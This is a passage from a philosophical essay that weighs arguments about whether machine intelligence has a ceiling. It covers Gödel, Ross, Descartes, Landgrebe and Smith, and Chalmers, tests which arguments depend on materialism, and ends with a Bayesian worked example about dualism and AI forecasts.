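Penrose expects science to explain consciousness, and he does not believe in an immaterial mind. But he thinks the explanation will need new physics that no computer can simulate, perhaps involving quantum effects in microtubules, the tiny tubes inside cells. Other scientists have doubted this, partly because the brain seems too warm for delicate quantum effects to matter. Even if Penrose is right, the ceiling applies only to computers, and engineers who understood the new physics might be able to build a machine that used it.

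Unlike many arguments against machine minds, the Gödel arguments imply a limit on performance, so *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts them among objections about which outputs a computer can produce from which inputs. But the limit is very narrow. Lucas claimed only that the mind can outdo any given machine in one respect, and his example is a sentence constructed so that the machine can't prove it. Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think that such sentences include the problems mathematicians care about.

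Recent machine proofs that had eluded human experts don't refute Lucas or Penrose, because a proof that a computer can check in Lean is a proof in a formal system, and Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out such proofs. But there is now much less reason to expect machines to remain worse than people at ordinary mathematics because they lack human insight.

### Thoughts with a definite content

The philosopher James Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, argued that some thinking can't be physical because it is too definite. Edward Feser (2013), who defends the argument, reduces it to three lines, which in plainer words are:

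1. Formal thinking, such as adding or making a valid inference, is determinate. Someone who adds is performing addition and not some other function.
2. No physical process is determinate in this way.
3. So formal thinking is not a physical process.

The second premise comes from a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke. He defined a function called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 has given the same answers that quus would give. Ross moves the point where the two functions differ beyond anything a machine will calculate in its lifetime. Everything the machine ever does will then fit both functions, just as many curves pass through the same finite set of points.

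For example, a pocket calculator with an eight-digit display shows an error if someone adds 1 to 99,999,999. People would say that the calculator adds but has run out of room. But its behaviour fits another rule equally well: add the numbers if the answer has at most eight digits, and otherwise display an error. The designers meant it to add, but Ross would say that nothing in the circuits determines which rule the calculator follows.

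Kripke's puzzle suggests that there is no fact about which function the machine performs. Ross concludes instead that the machine does not really add but "adds the way puppets walk". He says that people really do add. In his view, those who deny this contradict themselves, because anyone who claims that humans only approximate addition must have a definite idea of the addition they are failing to perform.

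But Kripke's puzzle was originally about people. A person, like a machine, has done only finitely many sums, and Kripke could find no image, feeling or remembered instruction that made the person mean "plus" rather than "quus". Calling the intellect immaterial doesn't help unless one can explain how an immaterial thing picks out one function. Ross could reply that we are certain we add, whether or not we can explain how. A materialist can be equally certain, and conclude that since people are physical, some physical processes can add.

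The argument remains in dispute. *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011) rejects both this argument and one by the philosopher Peter Geach. Feser (2013) answers several of Ross's critics in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*. Feser (2017) writes that the intellect survives death but can do little on its own, and compares death to a "full body amputation".

Ross's argument sets no limit on what machines can do. He says they may get the same results as people "perhaps even more reliably", and compares them to a flight simulator, which trains pilots although it never flies. He could accept that Claude helped to prove the Riemann Hypothesis and still deny that it understood a line of the proof. So no test score could count against his argument, and the argument gives no reason to expect scores to stop rising.

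The Vatican takes a similar position in *Antiqua et nova*, its January 2025 note on artificial and human intelligence. It objects to defining intelligence by the tasks a system can complete. In its view, human intelligence belongs to a whole person who has a body, lives in relationships with others and with God, and seeks what is true and good. It holds that AI can carry out sophisticated tasks but cannot think, and regards AI as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it.

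Most of this is about what machines are, not what they can achieve. The note even describes AI's capacities as seemingly limitless. It comes closest to a claim about performance when it says that AI can't currently reproduce moral discernment or genuine relationships. A machine might still give advice that most people consider wise, but the Vatican would say it had not exercised moral judgement, because it cannot take responsibility for the advice.

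### A non-physical cause of behaviour

René Descartes was an interactionist dualist, and he used this view to predict what machines would never do. The argument needs four steps:

1. Some human behaviour, such as conversation, depends on a non-physical mind that changes what the body does.
2. A machine has only physical parts.
3. No arrangement of physical parts could produce the same behaviour in another way.
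4. So machines will fail at that behaviour.

In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes imagined a machine that spoke when somebody touched it. He thought such a machine could never arrange its words to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. He also argued that machines might match or beat people at some tasks but would fail at others, because a machine would need a special arrangement of parts for each kind of situation, while reason works in all of them.

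His first prediction was wrong, at least for written conversation. Language models can answer almost anything people say to them, and in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues they were more persuasive than champion debaters. His second prediction has held up better, since AI systems still fail at some things that people find easy. But a single model can now write software, prove theorems and discuss poetry without a separate arrangement of parts for each task. A dualist who infers a ceiling from the remaining failures would have to say which of them will be permanent.

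The software architect Brendan Dixon hints at a similar view in Mind Matters' *The "superintelligent AI myth"* (2018). He largely agrees with Chollet's 2017 essay, but thinks it leaves out where intelligence comes from, and writes that language "rests on something more" than chemistry. He doesn't say what this is or what machines couldn't do without it. Language models now write fluently using only electronics, so even if human language depends on something more, fluent writing can be produced without it.

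A dualist could answer that the models learned from text written by people, so they are only reusing what real minds produced. This is reasonable, and it leads to a new prediction that machines will rearrange human ideas but never add to them. Models have solved mathematical problems that no human had solved, which counts against this prediction. Their solutions may combine known methods, but so does much of the mathematics that humans discover.

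The third step would be doubtful even if Descartes were right about the mind. A person tends a fire because they feel cold, but a thermostat keeps a room warm without feeling cold. The first step has had critics since 1643, when Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how something non-physical could move a body. Neuroscientists have not found brain cells that fire without a physical cause. They can't measure the brain precisely enough to rule out every small non-physical influence, but a dualist needs evidence that one exists.

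### Minds too complex to model

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reach as strong a conclusion as Descartes without a soul. They describe their position as a version of strict materialism, and argue as follows:

1. A computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only if it has an adequate mathematical model of that system.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human body in its natural and social environment. Such systems keep evolving, exchange energy with their surroundings and behave differently in different contexts.
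3. Complex systems are non-ergodic, so no amount of past data provides an adequate model of what they will do.
4. So no machine will ever have general intelligence.

A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at every possible case. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so gamblers who start with £100 have an average of about £13,150 after 100 rounds. But a typical gambler wins half the rounds and loses half. A win and a loss together multiply their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so after 100 rounds they have about 52 pence. The average is much higher because a few gamblers win far more than half their rounds.

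Machine learning usually assumes that a system will meet situations from the same distribution as its training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that if the world keeps changing, success on past data does not guarantee success in future. They are right, but a system can succeed without a guarantee. The gamble is also easy to model even though it is non-ergodic, as the calculation above shows. They acknowledge that the gamble doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which lack its recurring patterns. Their argument therefore depends on real systems having too few patterns to learn from, which non-ergodicity does not imply.

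Their first premise is also too strong if it means that a machine must model a person to be as intelligent as one. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human without a model of a human player. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain responds well to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and that this ability is intelligence. Yet they believe the brain is physical, and it doesn't contain a complete model of the world either. If the brain can cope using partial knowledge and rules of thumb, they need to explain why a machine could not.

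Landgrebe and Smith do answer two theoretical objections well. The first is that mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, over a limited range of inputs. They reply that this doesn't show that training will find the right network. The second appeals to Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate any physical system. They call this a conjecture, and add that simulating a brain from the laws of physics would require the exact state of about 10²⁶ particles, which nobody could measure. But engineers would face this problem only if they tried to copy a brain particle by particle.

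Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the evidence from benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed to solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some models could also reproduce reference solutions from memory. Leading models scored above 70% on this test, but when SWE-bench Pro came out, with code they should not have seen, they scored only about 23% on it. The new test was deliberately harder, so memory explains only part of the gap. Some of the flawed problems also rejected correct answers, which would have understated the models' ability.

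Landgrebe and Smith admit that bad benchmarks don't prove their case, but they also make a testable prediction. They expect machines to fail when tests use constantly renewed material that is absent from the training data. Questions about future events are a good test of this, because the answers don't exist when the model is trained, and elections and economies are the kind of complex system Landgrebe and Smith describe. In the summer of 2026, the AI team at Metaculus finished almost level with the professional forecasters. First Proof's unpublished problems are another test, though mathematics is the kind of orderly system that Landgrebe and Smith think computers can handle. Both results count against the prediction, though neither shows that machines can cope with everything people can.

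### Learning that would take too long

Iris van Rooij and colleagues offered a different impossibility argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They claimed to have proved that making a human-like machine by learning from human data is intractable, meaning that the work grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish it. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out their proof and argues that it fails. In outline, the proof is:

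1. An engineer has examples of situations and of what people did in them. The task is to find a reasonably short program that behaves appropriately at least slightly more often than random choice would.
2. Computer scientists have studied a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody supplies examples of questions with yes-or-no answers, and promises that either some short program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The puzzle is to say which.
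3. If a method could always carry out the engineer's task, it could also solve the puzzle, by looking for a program that beats guessing.
4. No fast method solves the puzzle, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.
5. So no fast method can learn to behave like a human.

Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found a gap between the third step and the conclusion. The puzzle's examples can come from almost any source that a computer can sample efficiently, while the engineer's examples come from human behaviour, so a method might learn from human behaviour and still fail on the puzzle. The proof shows only that no fast method learns from *every* source, which computer scientists already knew. Some sources, such as certain codes, scramble their inputs so thoroughly that a learner has almost nothing to learn from.

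To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy applies it to another task. The mathematics isn't specific to people, so if the proof worked, it would also show that no computer could learn to recognise the objects in photographs, which computers have done well since 2012. It would even rule out learning to sort images by whether they are brighter or darker than a medium grey. The mistake resembles concluding that every sudoku is hard because some are.

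Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players obey the rules of chess, and people who write English mostly follow its grammar. A learner can start with assumptions that suit this structure, as image-recognition networks start with assumptions that suit photographs. Guerzhoy thinks that to repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour exactly in mathematical terms and show that no helpful assumptions make it learnable. He considers these requirements fundamental barriers to this kind of proof, but he does not claim to have shown that a machine can learn to behave like a person.

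The argument is purely about computation, so materialists and dualists can both accept it. It predicts a limit on what machines do, but only for machines that learn from human examples, which AlphaZero did not. Recent language models make the prediction look implausible, since the task requires a program to do only slightly better than chance, and these models choose suitable replies far more often than that. Strictly, no finite record of success could refute the theorem, because it concerns how the amount of computation required grows as situations become more complicated. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't identify a level at which progress should stop.

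### Experiences that a mind cannot share

The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Limits of Intelligence*, discusses a limit that would apply to every mind, human or artificial. He takes the idea from Thomas Nagel's argument that humans cannot know what it is like to be a bat, which finds its way by echoes:

1. To know what an experience is like, one must have had experiences of a similar kind.
2. Any mind lacks some kinds of experience that other minds have or could have.
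3. Thinking, however clever, does not supply the missing experience.
4. So for any mind, there are facts that intelligence alone will not let it grasp.

McGinn concludes that this argument does not settle whether intelligence in general has limits. The argument concerns only facts about consciousness, so a mind might still be able to understand everything about the physical world. A scientist could, for example, learn everything about a bat's brain. Someone could also get round the problem by acquiring the missing experience, perhaps through a new sense organ.

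It doesn't predict any failure in behaviour either. Engineers built sonar without knowing what echolocation feels like, and a doctor who has never had a migraine can treat one. A machine without experiences wouldn't know what grief is like, but it might still predict what a grieving person will do, or write them a comforting letter. The persuasion experiments suggest that machines can already predict how people will react to an argument well enough to change their minds. Someone who counts knowing what grief is like as part of intelligence can say that the machine lacks something, but no test of its behaviour would reveal the lack.

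McGinn thinks a second argument does establish a limit. He says reality is finite, and a mind that understood all of it would have nothing left to be intelligent about. He compares this to checkers, where nobody can become vastly better than a good player. He guesses that humans are about nine-tenths of the way to the limit, and he expects little room for improvement in chess or arithmetic.

Chess ratings don't support McGinn, because the best programs are rated hundreds of points above the best human. Gödel's theorem is a problem for him in arithmetic, because it means there are always more truths to prove. He could say that most of those truths are not worth knowing, but then the limit depends on what people find interesting rather than on how much there is to know.

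## Which arguments need materialism

Anyone who doubts that superintelligent AI is possible has to reject one of three assumptions, according to the neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris, in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a talk from 2016:

1. Intelligence comes from information processing in physical systems.
2. People will keep improving their intelligent machines.
3. Humans are not at the peak of intelligence, or anywhere near it.

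The first assumption sounds like materialism. However, someone can believe in an immaterial soul without concluding that machines must stop short of people, and a materialist can still accept that machine intelligence has a ceiling. We can test whether an argument about a ceiling needs materialism by removing the premise that minds are physical and checking whether the argument still works. Many arguments depend instead on mechanism (engineers could in principle reproduce the brain's behaviour), on the computability thesis (a Turing machine could simulate every physical process), or on measuring intelligence by behaviour alone.

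In the table, "needs" means the argument fails without the premise. "Partly" means a weaker premise would be enough, or only part of the argument depends on the premise. "Conflicts" means the argument and the premise can't both be right. The last three rows are arguments that machines can reach or pass the human level.

| Argument | Materialism | Mechanism | Computability thesis | Behavioural measurement |
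|---|---|---|---|---|
| The highest possible score (AIXI) | No | No | Partly | Needs |
| Chollet's limit on learning | No | No | No | Needs |
| Physical limits on machines | No | No | No | No |
| Physical limits on every mind | Partly | No | No | No |
| Diminishing returns and limits set by the world | No | No | No | No |
| Deutsch: machines can't understand more than people | No | No | Needs | No |
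| Lucas: Gödel's theorem | No | Conflicts | Conflicts | No |
| Penrose: uncomputable physics in the brain | No | No | Conflicts | No |
| Ross: immaterial thought | Conflicts | No | No | Conflicts |
| Descartes: a non-physical cause of behaviour | Conflicts | Conflicts | Conflicts | No |
| Landgrebe and Smith; van Rooij and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Chalmers: copying a brain | No | Needs | Partly | Needs |
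| Chalmers: evolution | No | Needs | No | Needs |
| Harris: three assumptions | Partly | Needs | Partly | Needs |

No argument in the table needs the whole of materialism. As the last column shows, arguments that machines will succeed do need the behavioural premise, that behaviour is the measure of intelligence. Without it, a machine could succeed at a task and still lack intelligence, because the word may also mean understanding. Arguments that machines will fail don't need this premise, since a machine that can't do a task lacks intelligence on almost any definition.

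An argument that needs none of the four premises can still be bad. For example, Guerzhoy found a gap in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues.

### Limits that an immaterial mind would share

Under the mathematical measure of intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses its next action based on what it has perceived so far. It could be a computer program, a person pressing buttons, or a rule that no computer could follow. AIXI has the highest score of any agent, so it would outrank an immaterial mind as well as a machine.

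Hutter calls his assumption of a computable world "seldom essential". He is right about the existence of a highest score, because the limits on rewards and weights don't depend on computability. Someone who thinks the world contains uncomputable processes could add uncomputable environments to the list and reduce the other weights to keep the total within its limit. The best agent might then differ from AIXI, but a best agent would still exist.

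Computability matters more to the claim that no machine can reach the highest possible intelligence. AIXI's choices are uncomputable, so a mind that could do uncomputable things, as Penrose believes human minds can, could in principle match it exactly. A machine with unlimited memory could only approximate AIXI, but it could do so arbitrarily closely, so the disadvantage would be slight.

The measure does assume that an agent learns about the world only through its perceptions. In the three coin games, the best possible score was 0.75, because no agent can predict a fair coin. A clairvoyant who foresaw every toss would also win every round of the fair-coin game, and would score 0.875. Chollet's limit on learning depends on the same assumption. Nobody can be sure of finding one rule among 1,024 with fewer than ten yes-or-no experiments, unless they have another source of information, such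 as an angel telling them the answer. But people can believe in an immaterial mind without believing in clairvoyance. Thomas Aquinas, for example, thought the human intellect was immaterial and learned about the world through the senses.

Arguments from limits set by the world don't depend on a view of the mind either. Having a soul wouldn't help a player beat a perfect opponent at tic-tac-toe or make a researcher's cells grow faster in a dish. Interactionist dualism might add a limit of this kind, because elections and markets could be harder to predict if something non-physical influenced people's choices. But the effect can't be very large when many people are involved. Electricity companies forecast the next day's demand to within a few per cent, even though it depends on individual choices such as when to boil a kettle.

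Some people who reject materialist accounts of the mind already accept arguments of this kind. In Mind Matters, Brendan Dixon calls superintelligent AI a replacement "god" for people uncomfortable with traditional theism. He also repeats Chollet's example of children who grow up among animals and never learn to use human language unless someone rescues them young. The example is about what those children could do, so it works equally well whatever their minds consist of.

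### Physical limits on machines and on minds

Dualists and materialists agree that computers are physical, so on either view AI is subject to Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit, the physical limits on speed and memory, and the time signals take to cross a large machine. A dualist could even use these limits to argue for a ceiling that applies only to machines, since an immaterial mind might not need energy to think.

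Extending the limits to every mind requires assuming that physical processes produce all behaviour. This assumption is weaker than materialism, and many property dualists accept it. An interactionist dualist can reject it and say that a power supply of 20 watts limits the brain but not the mind.

But the mind has to communicate its thoughts through a body. A typist at 80 words a minute presses about seven keys a second. With a choice of 50 keys, that conveys at most about 40 bits a second, however brilliant the typist is. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted an AI to human speed and message length, it lost its advantage over coached experts. A soul acting through a human body would always be under that restriction, even if its powers of thought were unlimited.

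### What Deutsch needs

Of the arguments for a ceiling in the table, only Deutsch's fails if physics isn't computable. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he argues that machines with general intelligence must be possible because computers can in principle emulate any physical process. A forum thread, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, quotes his claim to have proved this in the 1980s using the quantum theory of computation. It also quotes his view that people who think such machines are impossible have not understood what this implies about brains. But a proof based on quantum theory holds only if quantum theory is correct, and Penrose expects the physics of the brain to go beyond it.

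Deutsch doesn't need such a strong premise to argue that thinking machines are possible. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) points out that he could cite the brain instead. If a brain can think, it seems natural that a machine could too.

He does need the premise for his claim that no machine could understand more than people can, because a person with enough time and paper can carry out any program by hand. If a machine used an uncomputable physical process, nobody could work through its steps on paper, and it might understand things that people never could. People usually cite Penrose's physics as a reason to think humans will stay ahead of computers, but it might equally allow engineers to build machines that surpass humans.

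Deutsch's argument for a ceiling on machine intelligence doesn't depend on materialism. Suppose that people have souls but that physics is computable. A person could still carry out any machine's program by hand, because the machine is entirely physical, even if the person isn't. A dualist can therefore agree with Deutsch that machines will never understand more than people, while doubting that machines will ever understand as much.

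### Copying a brain

Chalmers bases his main argument for human-level AI on the premises that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it within centuries, and that the emulation will behave roughly as the original does. He supports the first premise by comparing the brain with other organs, which all seem to consist of parts that interact according to laws.

Chalmers later offered a rough timetable for emulation. He thought people would probably be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allowed another century for the rest of the brain's structure and a third century for the body and its surroundings.

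A property dualist, such as Chalmers, can accept all three premises. An interactionist dualist will deny that the brain is a machine. After setting aside objections about algorithms and consciousness, Chalmers calls this perhaps the most important remaining form of resistance. He sees little evidence that anything non-physical affects the brain, and little reason to think that engineers couldn't emulate its effects if it did. But he doesn't consider the matter settled, and he accepts that human-level AI may be impossible if such an influence exists and nobody can emulate or create it.

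The argument therefore depends on whether engineers can reproduce whatever causes human behaviour, which could be possible even if the cause isn't physical. In 1950 Alan Turing discussed a religious version of the objection, that God gives souls to people but not to machines. He replied that people who built thinking machines would be doing only what parents do, which is to provide homes for souls that God creates. An interactionist who agrees with Turing has no reason to expect machines to fall short of people.

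In one sense, a machine could reproduce a person's behaviour, whatever causes it. A lifetime's conversations are finite, so a large enough table could list a suitable reply to everything other people might say. Ned Block described a machine like this in 1981. Nobody could build one, because there are about 10¹⁴³ possible 100-character remarks using only letters and spaces, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But because such a machine is possible in principle, an interactionist can claim only that no machine *of a practical size* could do what the soul does. Even if human behaviour has a non-physical cause, that is poor evidence about how large a machine would have to be to produce the same behaviour another way.

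The argument also doesn't need the computability thesis, because Chalmers doesn't require the AI to be an ordinary computer. Selmer Bringsjord objected that an AI limited to what a Turing machine can do could never create a system that does more. Chalmers answered that a computer might be able to control physical processes that it can't simulate. For example, no computer can produce truly random digits by calculation alone, but one with a radiation detector can record any number of them. An AI might similarly send out instructions for assembling a machine that no Turing machine could imitate. Such a machine might not be necessary, because if human thought is computable, the intelligence of everything from a mouse to Einstein is already within a Turing machine's abilities. Chalmers sees no reason to think that Einstein was near the limit of those abilities.

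Even a perfect copy of a brain would only be as intelligent as the original. To argue that AI will exceed human intelligence, Chalmers assumes that it will come from an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems, or will soon lead to such a method. Human reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. He expects programs and learning methods to be extendible, because people have been able to improve almost every program so far. An opponent could still argue that intelligence can't exceed the human level, or that people can't build anything that does, but neither claim depends on what minds are made of.

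### The argument from evolution

Chalmers also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He clarifies that evolution did this "mechanically and nonmiraculously". People with very different views of the mind can accept this historical claim, including property dualists and those who think that God created the laws of physics and then left them to operate. A materialist can reject the argument, because human intelligence may have required extraordinary luck, or a history too complicated for anyone to repeat.

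Luck is a serious problem for the argument, as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explained in a commentary on Chalmers's paper. Whether intelligent life evolves on one suitable planet in ten or only one in a trillion, everyone who wonders about the odds lives on a planet where it evolved. We may therefore learn little about the odds from our own existence.

One rule of reasoning, the self-indication assumption, favours the first figure because it would lead to far more intelligent beings. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to this rule. He also agrees with Shulman and Bostrom that octopuses are useful evidence, since they evolved intelligence separately from us, though he says the matter isn't clear-cut. He concludes that it is probably best to rely mainly on the brain emulation argument and secondarily on the evolutionary one.

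Chalmers argues that it would be a coincidence if evolution had stopped at the maximum possible intelligence. Someone who believes that God designed the human intellect directly can reply that God put it at the maximum on purpose. This supernatural premise does help the case for a ceiling at the human level. But believing in immaterial minds is no reason to think that ours are the best. Aquinas held that there are a vast number of angels, all with more powerful intellects than humans.

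### Harris's three assumptions

Harris bases his first assumption on the brain, where "there's just atoms". In an earlier essay, *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* (2015), he described the brain as 1,200 cubic centimetres of salty porridge and saw no reason why a digital computer couldn't have general intelligence too. According to *Sam Harris TED Talk*, Davey's (2016) summary of the talk for the Future of Life Institute, Harris reasons that ordinary matter can produce general intelligence in a brain, so nothing in principle prevents it from doing so in a machine.

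This inference leaves out a step, because a thing can be physical without anyone being able to build it, as with stars. Harris must assume mechanism, and also that engineers can reproduce the brain's abilities in practice as well as in principle. To conclude that *digital computers* can have general intelligence, he must also assume that computation is enough for it. Penrose rejects that assumption, though he doesn't believe in an immaterial mind.

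In another way, the first assumption is stronger than Harris needs. Some of Chalmers's critics said that intelligence involves understanding, a body or a culture as well as information processing. Chalmers replied that his arguments also work for understanding, and that engineers could give an AI a body and the company of other intelligent systems. Harris could say the same. He doesn't need machines to be conscious either, because his concern is what they might do to people "whether they're conscious or not".

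Harris also says that the rate of progress doesn't matter, because any progress will get us to general intelligence in the end. This is false if the gains shrink quickly enough, as in Chalmers's series, where each gain is half the previous one.

Harris relies on his third assumption, which he calls the crucial insight, to get from general intelligence to something far beyond it. The assumption is that people are nowhere near the peak of intelligence. He compares a chicken, an ordinary person and the mathematician John von Neumann, and judges it overwhelmingly likely that the range extends much further. That may be right, but his first assumption doesn't support it. Even if the world consists only of atoms, the highest possible intelligence could be slightly above von Neumann's or far above it.

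Harris adds that machines could surpass us through speed alone. If an AI were no cleverer than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT but thought a million times faster, it would do about 20,000 years of their intellectual work in a week. This would be possible even if nothing could be more intelligent than humans, though the AI would still have to wait for any experiments it needed.

### What each view of the mind predicts

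Materialism doesn't imply that machines will reach a ceiling soon or that they never will, just as we can't work out how fast aeroplanes can fly from the fact that they are physical. People who reject immaterial minds disagree about the ceiling. Landgrebe and Smith think that machines will never have general intelligence, Penrose thinks that computers have a ceiling, and Harris expects machines to exceed us in ways we can't imagine.

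Many versions of property dualism hold that physical causes determine all behaviour. A property dualist of this kind should make the same predictions about what machines will do as a materialist with the same evidence about chips, algorithms and brains. Other property dualists think that consciousness influences behaviour, and for forecasting purposes they belong with the interactionists.

Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons, one at a time, with silicon parts that respond to every signal exactly as the originals did. If such parts are possible, the person's consciousness might vanish suddenly, fade gradually or, as Chalmers thinks, remain. In all three cases, the person would give the same answers and play the same chess. So people who disagree about whether silicon can be conscious have no reason to disagree about how well it will perform.

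Views about consciousness could still affect progress indirectly. If enough people came to believe that advanced machines can suffer, they might ban such machines, whether or not the belief was true.

### How much a belief in dualism should change a forecast

Interactionist dualism can change a forecast if engineers cannot reproduce the non-physical part of the mind. To use invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that interactionist dualism is true and, if it is, a 50% chance that nobody can reproduce the non-physical part in a machine. The chance of a barrier is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. Suppose also that machines have an 80% chance of eventually matching people at every intellectual task if there is no barrier, and no chance if there is one. The overall forecast is 0.9 × 80% = 72%, eight percentage points lower than if dualism were ruled out.

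Now suppose a machine proves a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which this person thought would probably need a soul. They put the chance of this happening by now at 60% if there is no barrier, and at 10% rather than zero if there is one, because proving theorems might not need a soul. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each case by the chance of the proof in that case, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

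| Possibility | Before | Chance of the success | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing non-physical affects behaviour | 80% | 60% | 87.3% |
| Something does, and engineers can reproduce it | 10% | 60% | 10.9% |
| Something does, and engineers cannot reproduce it | 10% | 10% | 1.8% |

The barrier is now very unlikely, but interactionist dualism still has a probability of 12.7%, down from 20%. Even if further successes ruled out the barrier completely, that probability would fall only to about 11%, because a soul that engineers can reproduce leads to the same predictions as no soul. If the 80% figure stayed the same, the forecast would rise from 72% to about 79%.

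### Whether success is only imitation

A dualist could reply that the machine only imitated thinking, using proofs that people with souls had written. On this view, the success was just as likely with a barrier as without one, so the 10% in the table's third column should be 60%. None of the probabilities would then change, and the probability of a barrier would stay at 10%.

The calculation is correct, but anyone who makes this reply concedes that the barrier is no reason to expect machines to fail at proving theorems. If they make the same reply about every task, they have to return to the 80% forecast, because the barrier no longer limits what machines can do. They can still say, as Ross does, that machines don't really think, but they will make the same predictions as a materialist. The reply isn't unique to dualists, since John Searle made a similar one and regarded consciousness as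 a biological process.

To keep the lower forecast, a dualist has to name something that machines can't achieve by imitation. Surpassing human performance is a poor candidate, even if copying people can't achieve it, because AlphaZero surpassed every human at chess without any human games to copy. A narrower prediction might be safer and, if true, would still be a real ceiling. An example is that machines will prove other people's conjectures but never introduce a concept that mathematicians find worth adopting.

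Anyone who makes such a prediction has to treat the results as evidence for or against the barrier. In the example, someone who thought the machine had a 30% chance of proving the theorem even with a barrier should lower the probability of a barrier from 10% to about 5% if the machine proves it.
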